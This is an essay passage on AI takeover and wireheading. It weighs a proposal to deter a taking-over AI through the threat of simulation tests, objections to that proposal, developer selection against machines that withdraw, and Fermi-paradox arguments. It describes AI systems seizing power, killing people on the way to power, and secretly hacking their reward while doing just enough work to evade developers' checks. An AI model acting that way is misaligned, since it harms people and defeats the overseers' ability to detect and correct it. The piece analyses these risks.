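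A 2024 forum proposal describes a way to "bamboozle" an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's. People would make a promise on behalf of a future civilisation that has built safe superintelligence and spread through space, so nobody would have to deceive the machine today. That civilisation would run many convincing simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and see what the AI did after taking over.

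The AI would pass if it left people alive and free, and modified itself to keep doing so for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before it became intelligent enough to tell whether its world was simulated. In return, the civilisation would give it ten real planets. An AI that failed could expect, at best, a server to run on.

An AI that took over our world would have to consider that it might be facing this test. It would give up one planet by sparing the Earth if the world were real, and gain ten if it were simulated. If it valued planets equally, it should spare the Earth once it thought the chance of this test was more than 1 in 11.

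The proposal offers different terms to an AI that only wants to protect its reward or survive, which is also the kind most likely to withdraw. Such an AI would gain little from one more planet but lose everything if it were shut down. In the simulations, it would be sure to survive only if it built a successor that shared human goals and handed over power. If it merely left people alone, its survival would depend on a coin toss.

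Nate Soares objected that people's chance of building a safe superintelligence may be too small to make the promise worth much. He pictured the outcomes as branches of a quantum multiverse. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, the successful branches would make up about 1 part in 4 × 10²² of the total, and all their matter might not be enough to trade for a single star in the others. The proposal's author thinks the odds are much better than that, but admits that an AI might ignore arguments about simulations or kill many people on its way to power.

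Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a simpler plan in "What if we make it think it's in a simulation?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers would train a machine in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it couldn't be sure that it had reached the real world. They argue that reality is too large and detailed for a superintelligence to mistake for a simulation. Reality contains far more computing power than the machine uses, and a history that explains how the machine came to exist. It also responds in ways that people couldn't fake. For example, a superintelligence's trade on the stock market might lead to a billion more trades within a day, each with human intelligence behind it.

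Soares had earlier considered whether people could defeat such checks by altering the machine's memories of them. A suspicious machine could factor a large number and then rely on the factors in all its later work, so that false factors would cause errors throughout that work. He argued that anyone who understood a machine's mind well enough to hide all those errors could instead build a machine they didn't need to fool.

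The argument from size is convincing against developers using today's computers, but less so against the 2024 proposal, in which the simulators might have whole galaxies to work with. If Anyone Builds It answers that proposal by arguing that a machine has no particular reason to think remote simulators would reward mercy rather than punish it. A public promise to reward mercy is some evidence of what such simulators would want, but nobody can hold a future civilisation to it.

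Doubt about whether its surroundings are real can also make a machine more reckless, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5. Such doubt restrains a machine only if the machine also believes that someone is watching and will object.

### Developers would try again

A machine that satisfies itself and stops working is a failed product. In a 2019 discussion, Wei Dai expected its builders to try another design, which he thought would probably be unsafe too. Another participant expected the next attempt within a few weeks. A third thought the builders would keep adding obstacles to wireheading until a machine killed them in order to wirehead.

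Developers would therefore select against withdrawal by keeping the designs that stayed engaged with the world and discarding the rest. Even without this selection, a high rate of withdrawal gives little protection when there are many machines. If each of 100 independently designed machines had a 99% chance of withdrawing, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one didn't. In a later forum discussion, a participant argued that when many minds share a civilisation, those that wirehead stop competing and leave the others to shape the future.

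A defender could reply that machines built by similar methods aren't independent, so if one withdrew, most of the others might withdraw for the same reason. But developers could then prevent withdrawal in all of them with a single fix, and they would have a strong commercial reason to look for it.

Manheim's argument suggests a better reply. Selection can produce an engaged superintelligence only if some design becomes superintelligent without hacking its reward, and perhaps none would. The weakness of this reply is that developers only need to prevent reward hacking until the machine is capable of taking over.

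Failures might also persuade people to stop trying. The participant who expected another attempt within weeks made an exception for a spectacular accident, such as a machine hacking into nuclear weapons to send an electromagnetic pulse through its own circuits. A machine that quietly went idle probably wouldn't alarm anyone.

The selection objection is a strong reason not to count on withdrawal, but it doesn't show that the surviving machines would take over. Developers want systems that do useful work, and a machine could stay engaged with the world because it cared about the people in it.

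Developers can also discard only the failures they notice. A machine that secretly hacked its reward and did just enough work to avoid suspicion would survive every round of selection. It would not have withdrawn, because it would still be acting in the physical world to protect its reward.

### The silence of the sky

Some writers see evidence for withdrawal in astronomy. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when they seem to have had plenty of time to reach us. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, reports estimates that colonising the galaxy would take one million to 100 million years. The median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth.

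Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, offered a form of wireheading as the answer in Edge's *WHAT IS YOUR DANGEROUS IDEA?* (2006), where he suggested that aliens don't blow themselves up but "just get addicted to computer games" and forget to explore space. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2007) quotes his explanation that technology is even better at delivering "fake fitness", the feeling of survival and reproduction without the real effects, than at improving our actual prospects. Colonising the galaxy is much harder than pretending to have done it in a film. Miller made Bach's argument about whole species more than a decade before Bach's tweet, and he too had to assume that they would always choose the easier option.

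John Smart's *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", using ever smaller, denser and more efficient arrangements of matter until they enter something like a black hole. Smart's later account, in Centauri Dreams' *the goodness of the universe* (2021), includes a growing capacity for simulation in this inward development. His civilisations turn inward because they can compute and learn better there, not because they hack a reward or deceive themselves. In this they are much like an undeceived machine whose goals can be met inside a computer.

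Smart's hypothesis makes predictions that astronomers could test. Each civilisation's stray radio and television signals should cease "without exception" as it matures. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations would already have withdrawn. Smart allows for a few civilisations that resist the change, and calls them "developmental failures".

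Miller's explanation works only if every civilisation independently makes the same choice. Ćirković considers this a major weakness in any answer to the paradox and prefers explanations with few separate causes. If there had been 1,000 civilisations, each with a 99% chance of turning inward, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. Smart partly answers this objection by attributing all the cases to one universal process. But he argues for that process largely by analogy with the development of living things, and a rare civilisation that failed to turn inward could still spread across the galaxy.

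Ivliev (2026) estimates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that spreading to other stars would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a 1 GW data centre uses in about half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be at least a million probes within a few million years.

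Ivliev also argues that civilisations could both turn inward and expand, by doing most of their computing at home and sending backups to other stars. A withdrawn machine would also have a reason to send backups, since a disaster at home could destroy the computers that run its world. Ivliev considers backups rational whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of such a disaster, *V* is the value of surviving it and *c* is the cost of the backups.

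That formula leaves out how long the backups take to arrive. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe needs more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9999 per day would value an event 400 years away at less than a millionth of the same event today, so it might not send any backups. But a single machine that was more patient would break the silence if its probes were conspicuous enough for us to notice.

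The silence is weak evidence for withdrawal, because life or intelligence may be so rare that nobody else is out there. Even if machines elsewhere did turn inward, we couldn't infer from the silence that they left their makers unharmed. The sky would look just as quiet if they had seized their home planets to protect their computers and then stayed there.
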